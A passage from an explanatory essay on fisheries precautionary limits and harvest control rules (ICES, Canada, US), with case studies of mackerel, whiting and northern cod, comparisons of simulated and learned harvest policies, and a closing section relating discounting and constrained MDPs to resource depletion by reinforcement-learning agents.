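Bpa protects against a wrong estimate of today's stock, but it does not stop managers from choosing a harvest rate so high that ordinary bad years keep pushing the stock below the limit. ICES therefore also caps the harvest rate.

ICES usually expresses the harvest rate as fishing mortality, F, which treats fishing as steady through the year. If fish died of nothing else, an F of 0.24 would remove 21% of them in a year (1 − exp(−0.24)). The cap, which ICES calls Fp05, is the highest F at which the stock has no more than a 5% chance of being below Blim in any single year over the long run.

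Scientists find the cap by simulation. In the standard runs that Albertsen and colleagues describe, a program takes growth and survival rates from recent years, draws recruitment at random around the fitted curve, and simulates fishing the stock for 200 years. It keeps only the last 50 years, when the starting size no longer matters. Scientists repeat this at different values of F and note the value at which the risk reaches 5%.

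The MSY rate is then the F that gives the highest long-term yield or the cap, whichever is lower. For hake, yield is highest at an F of 0.24, far below the cap of 0.54, so the cap has no effect. The cap reduces the MSY rate to 0.375 for whiting and 0.32 for blue whiting. Albertsen and colleagues include a review in which the cap lowered the rate for 12 stocks and made no difference for 43.

The 5% risk used to set the buffered limit, Bpa, is the chance that a stock is already too small when a single estimate suggests otherwise, whereas the 5% used to set the cap, Fp05, is how often a stock will be too small over many years of fishing at the same rate. In its advice on Celtic Sea cod, ICES also warns against comparing the long-term risk with the forecast risk for next year.

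A 5% annual risk also means that a stock is below the limit in one year out of 20 on average. If years were independent, the chance of at least one such year in two decades would be 64%. Bad years for fish tend to come in runs, so the real chance is lower, but a stock that falls below the limit is likely to stay there longer.

### The harvest control rule

A harvest control rule turns the estimate of the stock into a permitted harvest. ICES uses this one for long-lived fish with good data:

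F = FMSY, when S is at or above the trigger

F = FMSY × S/trigger, when S is between Blim and the trigger

FMSY is the MSY rate after the cap, and S is the forecast spawning biomass for the year of the advice. Under the rule, F is constant when S is above the trigger and falls towards zero as S drops further below it.

In principle, the trigger is the lower edge of the range in which the stock normally fluctuates when fished at the MSY rate. Few stocks have been fished at that rate long enough to show what the range is, so ICES usually sets the trigger at the buffered limit, Bpa. Managers then start to cut the harvest rate when the stock falls below Bpa.

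Below the trigger, the catch falls faster than the stock, because managers take a smaller share of fewer fish. When the stock is at half the trigger, F is half the MSY rate, so the catch is about a quarter of what the full rate would take at the trigger.

When a stock is below Blim, ICES first checks whether the reduced F would bring it back above the limit in the short term. If not, ICES advises a lower catch that would. Under its technical guidelines (2024), ICES advises zero catch when no fishing rate gives the stock more than a 50% chance of being above Blim a year after the advice applies. This is a much weaker standard than the 95% chance ICES requires in the long run.

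The logistic stock from earlier, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, illustrates these steps. Suppose its limit is 200 tonnes and σ is 0.20, which puts the trigger at 278 tonnes. At 160 tonnes, the proportional cut would allow a catch of 18 tonnes. But the stock grows by only 54 tonnes that year, so it would end up at 195, below the limit. For the stock to reach the limit, the catch has to be just under 14 tonnes. At 100 tonnes, the stock would reach only 136 tonnes even without fishing, so the advised catch would be zero.

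In June 2025, ICES expected 110,427 tonnes of hake in 2026, well above the trigger of 78,405 tonnes. It therefore applied the full fishing mortality rate (F) of 0.24 and advised a catch of no more than 54,912 tonnes. Fishing at the cap of 0.54 would have nearly doubled the catch but left the stock below the trigger by 2027.

For whiting, ICES expected a stock of 11,182 tonnes, less than a third of the limit. The proportional cut alone would have given an F of 0.083 and a catch of 489 tonnes. ICES advised zero catch because the stock would reach only 16,046 tonnes by 2027 even without fishing. Catching the 489 tonnes would have lowered that forecast only slightly, to 15,867 tonnes. ICES (2025) also reports that a growing number of stocks in the Celtic Seas are below Blim.

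ICES had also advised zero catch of whiting for 2024 and 2025, but the quotas for British and European Union waters were 4,718 and 4,720 tonnes. The fleets caught 3,675 tonnes in 2024. Boats catch whiting together with other fish, so keeping the whiting catch at zero would probably have meant stopping other fishing too.

Quotas like these are relevant to a disagreement about how to calculate the cap. If the simulated managers cut F whenever the stock falls below the trigger, a higher normal rate looks safe. Albertsen and colleagues wanted to leave these cuts out of the calculation, because including them assumes that real managers will always make them. ICES's 2024 workshop recommended including them. Whiting managers have not followed the rule, which favours leaving the cuts out, at least for stocks where managers often exceed the advice.

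For some short-lived fish, ICES uses an escapement rule, which sets how much of the stock must be left in the sea to spawn rather than what share the fleet may take. The fleet may catch the rest. ICES also caps F when the stock is large, because its estimates are less certain then. Without the cap, a big overestimate in such a year could let the fleet take fish that the rule was meant to leave behind.

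### Canada and the United States

Canada's default guidance, as Albertsen and colleagues describe it, ties its thresholds to BMSY, the biomass that gives MSY. A stock above 80% of BMSY is healthy, and managers may fish it at up to the MSY rate. At or below 40% it is in the critical zone, where F should be zero. In the cautious zone between them, the maximum F falls in a straight line:

F = FMSY × (B − 0.4BMSY) / (0.8BMSY − 0.4BMSY)

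The example stock has a BMSY of 500 tonnes, so Canada's thresholds are 200 and 400 tonnes. If ICES also used a limit of 200 tonnes, with its trigger at 278, the rules would allow the following:

| Estimated stock (tonnes) | ICES: harvest rate | ICES: catch (tonnes) | Canada: harvest rate | Canada: catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.20 | 80 |
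| 300 | 0.20 | 60 | 0.10 | 30 |
| 250 | 0.18 | 45 | 0.05 | 13 |
| 210 | 0.15 | 32 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canada's rule starts to cut fishing earlier than the ICES rule and stops it at the limit. A stock of 300 tonnes grows by 54 tonnes in a year under Canada's rule and by 24 under the ICES rule, but Canada's rule also halves the fleet's catch. Simulations can show which rule works better over decades.

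Canada's default thresholds do not depend on σ, although under its policy scientists should account for uncertainty when they calculate reference points. The upper threshold is twice the lower one. The ICES formula would give the same ratio if σ were 0.42, so the Canadian margin is generous for a well-measured stock and about right for a poorly measured one.

But Canada's thresholds are only as reliable as the estimate of BMSY. ICES avoids using BMSY because estimates of it depend heavily on the assumption that ocean conditions will stay the same. As a result, its limits vary widely relative to BMSY. Albertsen and colleagues found that individual limits ranged from under 4% to 86% of BMSY, though the median was 39%, almost the same as Canada's limit. The median trigger was 60%, compared with Canada's 80%.

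The United States applies its buffer to the catch. Scientists calculate the overfishing limit, in tonnes, by multiplying the current stock by the highest acceptable fishing rate, usually the MSY rate or a substitute. Managers then choose an acceptable probability of overfishing, known as P*, which must be below 50%. The greater the uncertainty about the overfishing limit, the further below it the permitted catch has to be.

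If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, as in the ICES formula, the calculation is

permitted catch = overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

where z is the point on the bell curve with a share P* of the area below it. For a P* of 40%, z is −0.253. With σ at 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−0.127), or about 0.88, so an overfishing limit of 100 tonnes becomes a permitted catch of 88. A P* of 30% would allow 77 tonnes, and a P* of 5% only 44. Here σ should cover errors in both the stock estimate and the fishing rate, so it will usually be larger than the σ behind Bpa.

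The American 40% risk is less reckless than it sounds next to the 5% that ICES accepts, because the two figures refer to different events. The 40% is the chance of fishing somewhat too hard in one year. If the fleet takes 24% of the example stock instead of 20%, the stock falls from 500 tonnes to 480, and managers can correct the mistake the next year. The 5% is the chance that the stock is already so small that reproduction suffers.

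American managers also usually reduce the fishing rate when a stock falls below BMSY. If it falls below a minimum size, typically half of BMSY, they have to adopt a rebuilding plan. Albertsen and colleagues point out that the American tests of fishing rate and stock size can give different results, because boats can be overfishing a stock that is still large and even growing.

### Who chooses the risk

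The data can tell a manager how large σ is, but not how much risk to accept. For Celtic Sea whiting, with σ at 0.20, the formula gives these buffered limits:

| Accepted risk that the stock is below Blim | Buffered limit (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 58,200 |
| 5% | 50,800 |
| 10% | 47,300 |
| 20% | 43,300 |
| 50% | 36,600 |

If managers accept only a low risk, they cut the catch earlier and more often. Some of those cuts will prove unnecessary, and crews and processing plants will have lost income because of them. If managers accept a higher risk, they will sometimes fail to cut when they should, and people who depend on the stock later will bear the loss. Choosing a level of risk requires judging how bad each mistake is and whose losses count for more. Better surveys narrow the buffer at every level of risk, but they don't show which level is right.

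When ICCAT's scientists defined their limits, they wrote that the acceptable chance of crossing one depends on how severe the consequences would be, and that managers should set that chance in consultation with scientists. In tests by New Zealand's scientists, a harvest strategy must have at least a 50% chance of reaching the target biomass, no more than a 10% chance of crossing a "soft" limit that calls for a rebuilding plan, and no more than a 2% chance of crossing a "hard" limit at which managers consider closing the fishery.

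In the United States, eight regional councils write the rule for the buffer into their fishery plans, and their scientific committees apply it. The councils cannot set a quota above the resulting catch limit. NAFO likewise leaves the choice of risk level to managers and the calculation to scientists.

At ICES the division between scientists' and managers' decisions is less clear. Its working group wrote in 2001 that the buffer depends partly on how much risk managers are willing to accept, and that adopting a buffered limit requires discussion with them. In practice, scientists use the same 5% risk in the formula for hake, whiting and blue whiting. Using one figure makes advice easier to compare, but it means accepting the same risk for a stock that recovers quickly as for one that may not recover at all. Lordan and colleagues report a concern that scientists who redesign the thresholds could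 make decisions that belong to managers.

Governments that accept the 5% rule can choose to fish below the MSY rate. In CCB's *Joint NGO recommendations on Baltic Sea fishing opportunities for 2026*, environmental groups urge ministers to set catches well below that rate so that Baltic stocks recover quickly. ICES's 2024 workshop also found benefits in fishing below it, though the main drawback was that fleets would catch less in the short term.

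## What simulations and fishing records show about buffered limits

Nobody can run two harvest control rules on the same fish stock and compare the results, so scientists run them on simulated stocks. In management strategy evaluation, they simulate the whole cycle of measurement, decision and stock response:

1. They build a model of the stock, called the operating model, which stands in for nature. It determines how the fish grow, breed and die, and how much good years differ from bad ones.
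2. They simulate a survey by taking the true size of the stock and adding an error of realistic size.
3. They feed the survey result, and never the true size, into the harvest control rule, which gives a permitted catch.
4. They subtract the catch from the true stock, sometimes with an extra amount for fleets that exceed their quotas, and the model calculates the next year's stock.
5. They repeat this for decades of simulated time, in hundreds of runs with different random errors and weather. Then they record the average catch, how much it varied, and how often the stock fell below its limit.

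Analysts usually repeat the whole test with other operating models, such as one with slower growth or one with depensation, because a rule that works only when the stock behaves as expected is a poor choice.

The example stock, with r = 0.4 and K = 1,000 tonnes, can illustrate three years of the cycle. Suppose it starts at 300 tonnes and every survey overestimates it by 20%. The ICES rule has a limit of 200 tonnes and a trigger of 278 tonnes, and Canada's thresholds are 200 and 400 tonnes.

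| Start of year | True stock under the ICES rule (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) | True stock under Canada's rule (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 72 | 300 | 58 |
| 2 | 312 | 75 | 326 | 75 |
| 3 | 323 | 78 | 339 | 81 |
| 4 | 333 | | 348 | |

Under Canada's rule, the fishery lands about 10 tonnes less over the three years and leaves about 15 tonnes more in the water. If the surveys stay 20% too high, the stock settles at 400 tonnes instead of 500 under both rules. The survey estimate is then 480 tonnes, which is above both triggers, so each rule allows a catch of 20% of 480 tonnes, or 24% of the real stock. An earlier trigger speeds up the recovery, but it doesn't correct a survey error that is always in the same direction.

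*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* points out that analysts choose the candidate rules before they run any simulations, so they cannot find a better rule outside that set. National law may narrow the choice further.

### What a default rule costs

In that study, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues searched for better rules for walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 specially licensed lakes in Alberta. The operating model tracks fish of 20 ages. Walleye numbers depend on rare bumper years, and the model gives each year a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The simulated survey has a typical error of 10%.

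The team compared four kinds of rule. One took a constant share of the stock, 13.2% a year, which gave the highest yield of any constant rate. Canada's default rule used the same maximum rate but reduced it when the stock fell below 80% of a reference biomass and stopped fishing below 40%. A tuned rule had the same shape as the default, but an optimisation program chose both thresholds and the maximum rate. The fourth was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The team then tested each rule on the fishery in 500 simulated runs of 1,000 years.

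| Rule | Average total yield (kg per hectare) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian default | 228.6 | 25.0 |
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 22.7 |
| Learned policy | 250.3 | 22.8 |
| Tuned rule | 252.8 | 25.3 |

The default yielded about 10% less than the tuned rule. This gap of 24 kg is real, because with 500 runs the averages are accurate to about 1 kg. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues describe nearly all the rules as equally good at producing yield, and the spreads do overlap, but the spread reflects how much luck affects a single run. If the yields follow a bell curve, a random run under the default would beat a random run under the tuned rule about a quarter of the time. The gap between the tuned rule and the neural network is small enough to be chance.

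The tuned rule produces its extra yield by allowing much heavier fishing. It closes the fishery only when the survey falls below 0.42 kg per hectare, while the default closes it at about 0.73. Its maximum harvest rate is 63%, which applies only when the stock is large. At 1.45 kg per hectare, where the default reaches its maximum of 13.2%, the tuned rule allows about 38%.

The results don't show whether that is reckless. The reward was the total catch, with no separate penalty for collapse, so a collapse lowered a rule's score only by reducing the catch. The study does not report how often each rule drove the stock below a limit. Its operating model also makes it easier for a depleted stock to recover, because it has no depensation, and each spawner produces more young as spawners become fewer. The study therefore measures how much catch is lost under the default rule, but not how much the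 rule reduces the risk of collapse.

Two further tests changed the reward. When it favoured steady catches over occasional large ones, the default again did worst, about 9% below the constant rate, as one would expect from a rule that closes the fishery and so makes catches less steady. When only large, old fish counted, a neural network that also used the average weight of the fish as an input scored about 30% more than any other rule. Its policy was to let an unusually numerous generation grow up and then fish it heavily.

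The tuned rule scored slightly below the default on large fish, even though the program could have chosen the default's thresholds. The program tried only 70 settings and evidently missed better ones, so a tuned rule may not be the best possible rule.

In Rawat's logistic fishery test, one of the seven methods used a cruder kind of caution, a fixed catch of half the MSY. It earned 487.5 units of profit, nearly half less than the optimal policy's 935 or so. The stock stayed at around 85% of its carrying capacity, far more than it needed for safety. A cautious manager loses less when the catch can rise and fall with the stock. In the logistic model, fishing at 80% of the MSY rate reduces the catch by only 4%.

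| Method | Shortfall from the optimal policy (units of profit) |
|---|---|
| Two planners that estimate the growth curve | 14 and 15 |
| Q-learning | 275 |
| Fixed catch of half the MSY | 447 |
| Genetic algorithm | 706 |
| Maximising current profit | 753 |

Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state by trial and error, beat the fixed catch without a model of the fish. The genetic algorithm, which bred and selected fixed catches partly on a single period's profit, did far worse, and in some of its 20 runs it settled on a catch that emptied the stock. None of the seven methods used a buffered limit, and all were given the exact size of the stock, so the test doesn't show how well such limits handle measurement error.

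### How real stocks have fared

Simulations leave out much of what happens in real fisheries, such as ministers not following the rule. In its 2025 review of 2,570 marine stocks, FAO classed 64.5% as fished within biologically sustainable levels and 35.5% as overfished, up from about 10% in 1974. The sustainably fished stocks tend to be larger, and they supplied about 77% of the landings that FAO assessed. The share of stocks fished sustainably was about 93% in the north-east Pacific but only 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

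The United States, which requires catch limits and rebuilding plans by law, does better than the world average. Its fisheries agency, NOAA, reported for 2023 that 94% of stocks with a known status were not being fished too hard and 82% were not overfished. NOAA and FAO define their categories differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

Countries that set buffered limits also tend to have better surveys, more inspectors and fewer people who depend on fishing to eat, so we can't credit the whole difference to the limits. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that regions with less developed management had three times the harvest rates and half the stock abundance of intensively managed ones. This comparison supports management as a package, but it cannot isolate the effect of the buffer.

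Zimmermann and Werner (2019) tried to separate the effect of management on fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic from other causes, and concluded that better management was the main driver of the stocks' recovery. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues cite this work but add that the stocks that recovered most strongly had also produced record generations of young while the stocks were small. Both explanations can be true, because lower fishing lets more of an unusually large generation survive to spawn, though managers cannot produce such a generation at will.

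Results within Europe are mixed. ICES (2025) reports that many Celtic Seas stocks have had poor recruitment in recent years even though fishing mortality has fallen over the past decade. Colm Lordan, chair of ICES's advisory committee, said fishing was probably not the only problem there but was the only factor managers could control, according to WeAreAquaculture's *ICES issues 2026 fishing advice for key European regions, urges catch bans*. The same article describes steadier conditions for several North Sea species, but North Sea cod is an exception. In October 2026, *Gjev todelt kvoteråd om nordsjøtorsk også i år*, from Norway's marine research institute (Havforskningsinstituttet), put two of the cod's three substocks below the critical level.

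Herring in the Celtic Sea are still depleted, PelAC's *MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) notes, although ICES has advised zero catch for over a decade and fishing mortality has been low. A harvest control rule can remove fishing pressure, but it cannot make the fish reproduce. This strengthens the argument for acting before a stock reaches its limit, since stopping fishing afterwards may not bring the stock back.

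### Estimates that later prove too high

All these status figures depend on estimates of stock size, which may be too optimistic. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar et al., *Science*, 2024) compared biomass estimates made at the time for 230 fisheries with later estimates for the same years. Later assessments have more information because they use data on how many fish of each generation eventually turned up in catches and surveys.

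The original estimates were generally higher than the later ones for stocks that were overfished, of low commercial value or in warming regions. Reported recoveries of overfished stocks often shrank or vanished in the later estimates. After correcting for this bias, Edgar and colleagues calculated that 85% more stocks than currently recognised had probably fallen below a tenth of their highest recorded biomass.

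The ICES buffer allows only for random error, so if the bias is worst in overfished stocks, the buffer is least reliable where managers need it. A wider margin for every stock would be too broad a remedy, since the healthy and valuable stocks did not show the same bias.

Froese and Pauly supported the finding in a commentary in the same issue, arguing that current models overestimate how productive stocks are and how fast they recover. But a later assessment is still an estimate, and it often shares assumptions with the earlier one, so comparing the two shows how much they disagree, not how far the earlier one was from the truth. Sorting stocks by status can also exaggerate the bias. If an assessment is revised downwards by chance, the stock is more likely to be classed as overfished, and its earlier estimate will then look too high.

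A change in a stock's estimated tonnage may also be a poor guide to whether the stock is in danger, because scientists often revise the limit at the same time. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14 and in divisions 9.a* (2025) describes a new assessment model that raised the estimated size of the mackerel stock. The limit also rose, and the new estimate was below the new limit.

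### Mackerel on the edge of its limit

The countries that fish north-east Atlantic mackerel have long disagreed about how to share it. They include Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, Russia and members of the European Union. Each sets its own quota, and the total regularly exceeds the scientific advice. ICES calculates that catches have averaged 39% above the advice since 2010.

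| Year | ICES advice (thousand tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas (thousand tonnes) | Catch (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 |
| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (estimate) |

Between 2016 and 2025, the fleets took about 2.4 million tonnes more than ICES had advised. The spawning stock in 2025 was about 2.7 million tonnes. Many of the excess fish would have died of other causes by then, so leaving them in the sea would not have doubled the stock. Norwegian scientists quoted by FiskerForum say the stock declined between 2013 and 2022 mainly because of poor recruitment, though countries were also fishing it harder than ICES recommended.

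ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) placed the stock above its limit and its trigger, and advised a catch of 576,958 tonnes for 2025. A year later, ICES placed the stock below both and advised no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026, a cut of 70%. It gave three reasons: the stock had shrunk, the new model had changed the assessment of the stock, and a stock below its limit needs an extra cut in catch to recover.

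The limit, Blim, was now 3.07 million tonnes. It is the lowest spawning biomass that had produced good recruitment in the past. With σ at 0.179, the buffer put the trigger at 4.12 million. ICES estimated the 2025 stock at 2.74 million tonnes, 11% below the limit. It then calculated what different catches in 2026 would do:

| Choice for 2026 | Fishing mortality, F | Catch (tonnes) | Chance that the stock is below the limit in 2027 |
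|---|---|---|---|
| No fishing | 0 | 0 | 39% |
| ICES advice | 0.072 | 174,357 | 50% |
| Proportional cut only | 0.127 | 299,010 | 57% |
| Full MSY rate | 0.191 | 435,390 | 65% |
| 20% less than the 2025 catch | 0.27 | 604,114 | 73% |
| Same catch as in 2025 | 0.36 | 755,143 | 79% |

The proportional cut gives an F of 0.191 × 2.74/4.12 = 0.127. That rate would have left the stock below its limit in 2027, so ICES chose the lower catch that gave an even chance of recovery.

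This makes the advice extremely sensitive to the forecast, because it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. ICES forecast that with no fishing the stock would be 3.22 million tonnes in 2027, only 157,000 tonnes above the limit. Each tonne caught in 2026 lowers the forecast by about 0.9 tonnes, so the fleets could take about 174,000 tonnes before the forecast fell to the limit. If the forecast had been 5% lower, ICES would have advised zero catch. If it had been 3 or 4% higher, the proportional cut would have been enough, and the advice would have been around 300,000 tonnes.

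No fisheries forecast is accurate to within 5%. ICES warned that more than 40% of the forecast biomass was fish aged two and three, whose numbers it had to assume.

Norway, the United Kingdom, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed on a quota of 299,010 tonnes. The Faroese government said this followed ICES's FMSY principle, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. ICES's table lists this figure as the proportional cut without the extra step for a stock below its limit, so the four countries dropped the part of the ICES rule that reacted most sharply. ICES had warned that catches above its advice might make the stock less likely to recover above the limit.

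The four countries in the deal had taken about 71% of the 2024 catch, and countries outside it had taken the rest. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) put the expected catch for 2026 at around 400,000 tonnes, more than twice the advised amount. In June 2026 the European Union, the United Kingdom and Iceland decided to close their ports to Russian vessels carrying more mackerel than an agreed limit, according to Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026).

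### A doubling and an 11% cut

On 30 September 2026, ICES advised a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes for 2027. *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported an increase of 102%, while NewsIreland.EU reported that scientists wanted to cut the catch by 11%. Both were right, because Jonassen compared the new advice with the old advice and NewsIreland.EU compared it with what the fleets were expected to catch.

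| What the 2027 advice is compared with | Tonnes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| ICES advice for 2026 | 174,357 | +102% |
| The four countries' quota for 2026 | 299,010 | +18% |
| Expected catch in 2026 | about 400,000 | −11% |
| ICES advice for 2025 | 576,958 | −39% |
| Estimated catch in 2025 | 755,143 | −53% |

The four countries' "48% reduction" involved a similar choice, since it is relative to the 2025 advice. Their quota was 60% below the 2025 catch.

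The new advice is double the 2026 advice, but fleets caught so much more than the 2026 advice allowed that they would have to cut their catch to follow the new one. The change in catch matters more to the fish than the change in advice, so the reported cut is the better guide to what should happen at sea, while the reported doubling is more useful for understanding how the rule worked.

The stock had changed much less than the advice. *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026) gives the latest estimate as 3.2 million tonnes, roughly 16% above the figure of about 2.75 million that ICES had forecast for 2026 a year earlier. An error of that size is ordinary for a σ of 0.179. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026), the Norwegian institute's announcement, describes the stock as just above the critical limit and says that this has a large effect on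 the quota advice. The institute's *Går ut med foreløpig toktrapport fra makrelltoktet* (2026) had reported slightly more young mackerel in that summer's survey, but still few older ones.

Jonassen says the stock is now above the "precautionary limit", a phrase that is easy to misread. The stock has passed Blim, the danger level of 3.07 million tonnes. But if ICES has kept the 2025 thresholds, the stock is still about a fifth below the buffered limit of 4.12 million tonnes, and managers should still be holding fishing to a reduced rate.

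The improvement does not vindicate the countries that set the 2026 quota, although a spokesman for the Scottish industry told Strong that it did. The higher estimate would have appeared under either quota, because mackerel spawn early enough in the year that the 2026 catch has little effect on the 2026 spawning stock. In ICES's forecasts, raising the catch from 174,357 to 435,390 tonnes lowered that year's spawning stock by less than 2%. Most of the effect comes later. ICES forecast that taking 400,000 tonnes instead of 174,357 would leave about 200,000 fewer tonnes of spawning fish in 2027. Setting the higher quota was a gamble with a 43% chance of success, whether or not it pays off.

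### When a small change in the stock moves the quota a lot

To stop a decline, a rule has to reduce fishing steeply at some point, which can make the cut abrupt, as it was for mackerel. At exactly Blim, the proportional formula would allow an F of 0.142. At the 2025 stock, which was 11% smaller, it lowered F only slightly, to 0.127. The recovery requirement, which applies only to stocks below the limit, then lowered F to 0.072 and so accounted for most of the reduction.

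The advised catch for herring off western Scotland was cut even more sharply, to 24 tonnes for 2027, 98% less than for 2026, after the survey index of spawning biomass fell by 87%, according to PelAC's *Herring Fishing Opportunities advice* (2026). A rule that cuts the fishing rate in proportion to biomass can easily produce a drop this large, because the lower rate applies to a smaller stock. If a stock at its trigger falls to 13% of its size, the catch falls to 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%, of its earlier level. This is the right response if the fish are gone, but if the survey missed them, the rule has closed a fishery because of a measurement error.

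Governments are also most tempted to ignore cuts when they are sharp. BIM's *ICES advice*, from Ireland's fisheries development agency, estimated that the 2026 mackerel advice would reduce the Irish quota from 39,914 tonnes to 10,907. It expected the value of Ireland's catch of open-water fish to drop by 35%, mainly because of mackerel. A processing plant that has to pay its workers through such a year may close before the catch increases the next year.

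Managers could limit how far the quota may change from one year to the next. This would smooth out errors in the estimates but delay the response to a real decline. In ICES's table, a 20% cap on the yearly reduction in the mackerel catch would have allowed 604,114 tonnes in 2026, with a 73% chance that the stock would be below its limit in 2027. Starting to cut earlier, while the stock is still well above the limit, would allow more gradual reductions without that risk, but it would also mean smaller catches in many years when the stock was never in danger.

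A learning agent with a steep constraint near its limit would have the same problem. A 3% error in its estimate of the resource could nearly double what it was allowed to take, and a 5% error the other way could stop it altogether. Its designers could test for this beforehand by simulation, as fisheries scientists do. In the *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the four mackerel countries asked ICES to evaluate a draft long-term strategy, which they hoped to use when setting the 2027 quota.

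### Northern cod and a limit that moved

Canada's northern cod, by contrast, went from below its limit to above it because government scientists lowered the limit. For years after the 1992 closure, they used the average spawning biomass of the 1980s as the limit. By that standard, the stock was still at only about half its limit in 2021, deep in the critical zone. In 2023 the scientists extended their model back to the 1950s and adopted a much lower limit, which put the same stock in the cautious zone.

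In June 2024 the government ended the moratorium and set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. It had already allowed a limited inshore fishery to take about 13,000 tonnes the year before, so the increase was only about 5,000 tonnes. For 2025 the government raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes.

The new limit may well be better than the old one, because a longer record covers more combinations of stock size and recruitment, and there was no particular reason to think the 1980s average marked the point where reproduction begins to fail. But moving the limit had a larger effect on the stock's official status than two decades of slow growth. Mackerel went from above its trigger to below its limit partly because scientists revised a model, and northern cod left the critical zone for a similar reason. The buffer formula accounts for error in the stock estimate but treats the limit as known, even though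 the limit was at least as uncertain as the stock estimate in both fisheries.

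## Constrained Markov decision processes and the missing buffer

An agent that cared enough about later rewards would look after a slow-growing stock even with no limit imposed, because that would earn it more. In 1973, Colin Clark of the University of British Columbia worked out when this fails for a fishing company. Economists had mostly blamed overfishing on competition between boats, but Clark argued that even a company with sole rights to a stock "might actually prefer extermination to conservation", as the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes him. As in the earlier example of whales, the company would prefer extermination when the discount rate is higher than the fastest rate at which the fish can multiply.

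An agent's discount factor γ also implies a discount rate, 1/γ − 1, which is about 1% a step at γ = 0.99. A resource that regrows by at most 0.1% a step grows much more slowly than that. If the stock in the earlier example, with its carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, had r = 0.001 per step, an agent that caught everything in the first step would earn 1,000. An agent that caught 500 tonnes and then took the maximum sustainable yield of 0.25 tonnes a step would earn only about 525, because at this discount factor an endless income of 0.25 a step is worth about 25.

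Growth of 0.1% a step can be fast by human standards. If the agent acts every ten minutes, the resource can grow by 15% a day, and the agent still does best to exhaust it, because it values a reward a day later at only 24% of its full value. Its designers could raise γ above 0.999, but returns that depend on thousands of later steps are noisier and harder to learn.

Clark's result requires, among other conditions, that a fish sell for more than it costs to catch even when hardly any are left (Sinn, 1982, *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*). If a boat catches 1% of the stock in a day, and a day at sea costs as much as two tonnes of fish are worth, fishing becomes unprofitable once the stock falls below 200 tonnes. Sinn notes that shoaling fish such as the anchoveta may stay cheap to catch down to the last shoal.

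Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn replied to Clark in 2007 with calculations for two tuna stocks, a prawn and the orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, they found that fishing would become unprofitable long before any of the four died out. That rules out deliberate extinction, but a stock can be far below its limit and still be profitable to fish. Costs restrain software even less, because an app pays almost nothing to send a notification, so sending more can be worthwhile even when very few users still respond.

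Clark also assumed that every extra tonne is worth the same. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser dropped this assumption in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* and found that a high discount rate then makes extinction the best plan only if the stock starts small. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) considered a species that dies out below some minimum population. A stock that starts just above that minimum grows so slowly that the owner would wait almost forever for a good catch. Fishing it to extinction is then the most profitable plan at any discount rate, however low, as long as the last fish are worth catching.

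*Optimal sustainable harvesting of populations in random environments* (2018) also cites an earlier finding that, when populations vary randomly, immediate extinction is often the most profitable plan even at discount rates below the critical rate that models without randomness predict. The paper itself maximises the long-run average catch without discounting, and its best strategy never exhausts the population. An agent trained to maximise average reward would therefore have no reason to empty a stock, but it could still do so by mistake if it overestimated the stock or its growth. Designers who want protection from such mistakes need an explicit limit.

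### A cap on expected cost

The usual way to add a limit is the constrained MDP, whose standard definition comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy and J(π) is its expected discounted total reward. Along with the reward, the environment returns a cost at each step, and J_C(π) is the expected discounted total of those costs. The designer chooses the limit, d.

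For a fish stock, the cost could be 1 in each step when the stock is below its limit and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, a stock that is always below its limit has a total cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. A cost limit of 0.05 on this scale looks like a rule that the stock may spend 5% of its time below its limit.

Suppose the slow stock has a limit of 200 tonnes and the designer allows no violations. The impatient agent catches 800 tonnes in the first step, holds the stock at exactly 200, and catches the 0.16 tonnes it grows in each later step. This earns about 816. The designer meant 200 tonnes as a level to avoid, but it has become the target because it is the optimal level for this agent. Any overestimate of the stock now leaves the real stock below the limit. The definition of a constrained MDP has no term for how wrong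 the estimate could be.

### Learning the right fine

Most algorithms for constrained MDPs turn the limit into a fine. They maximise

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

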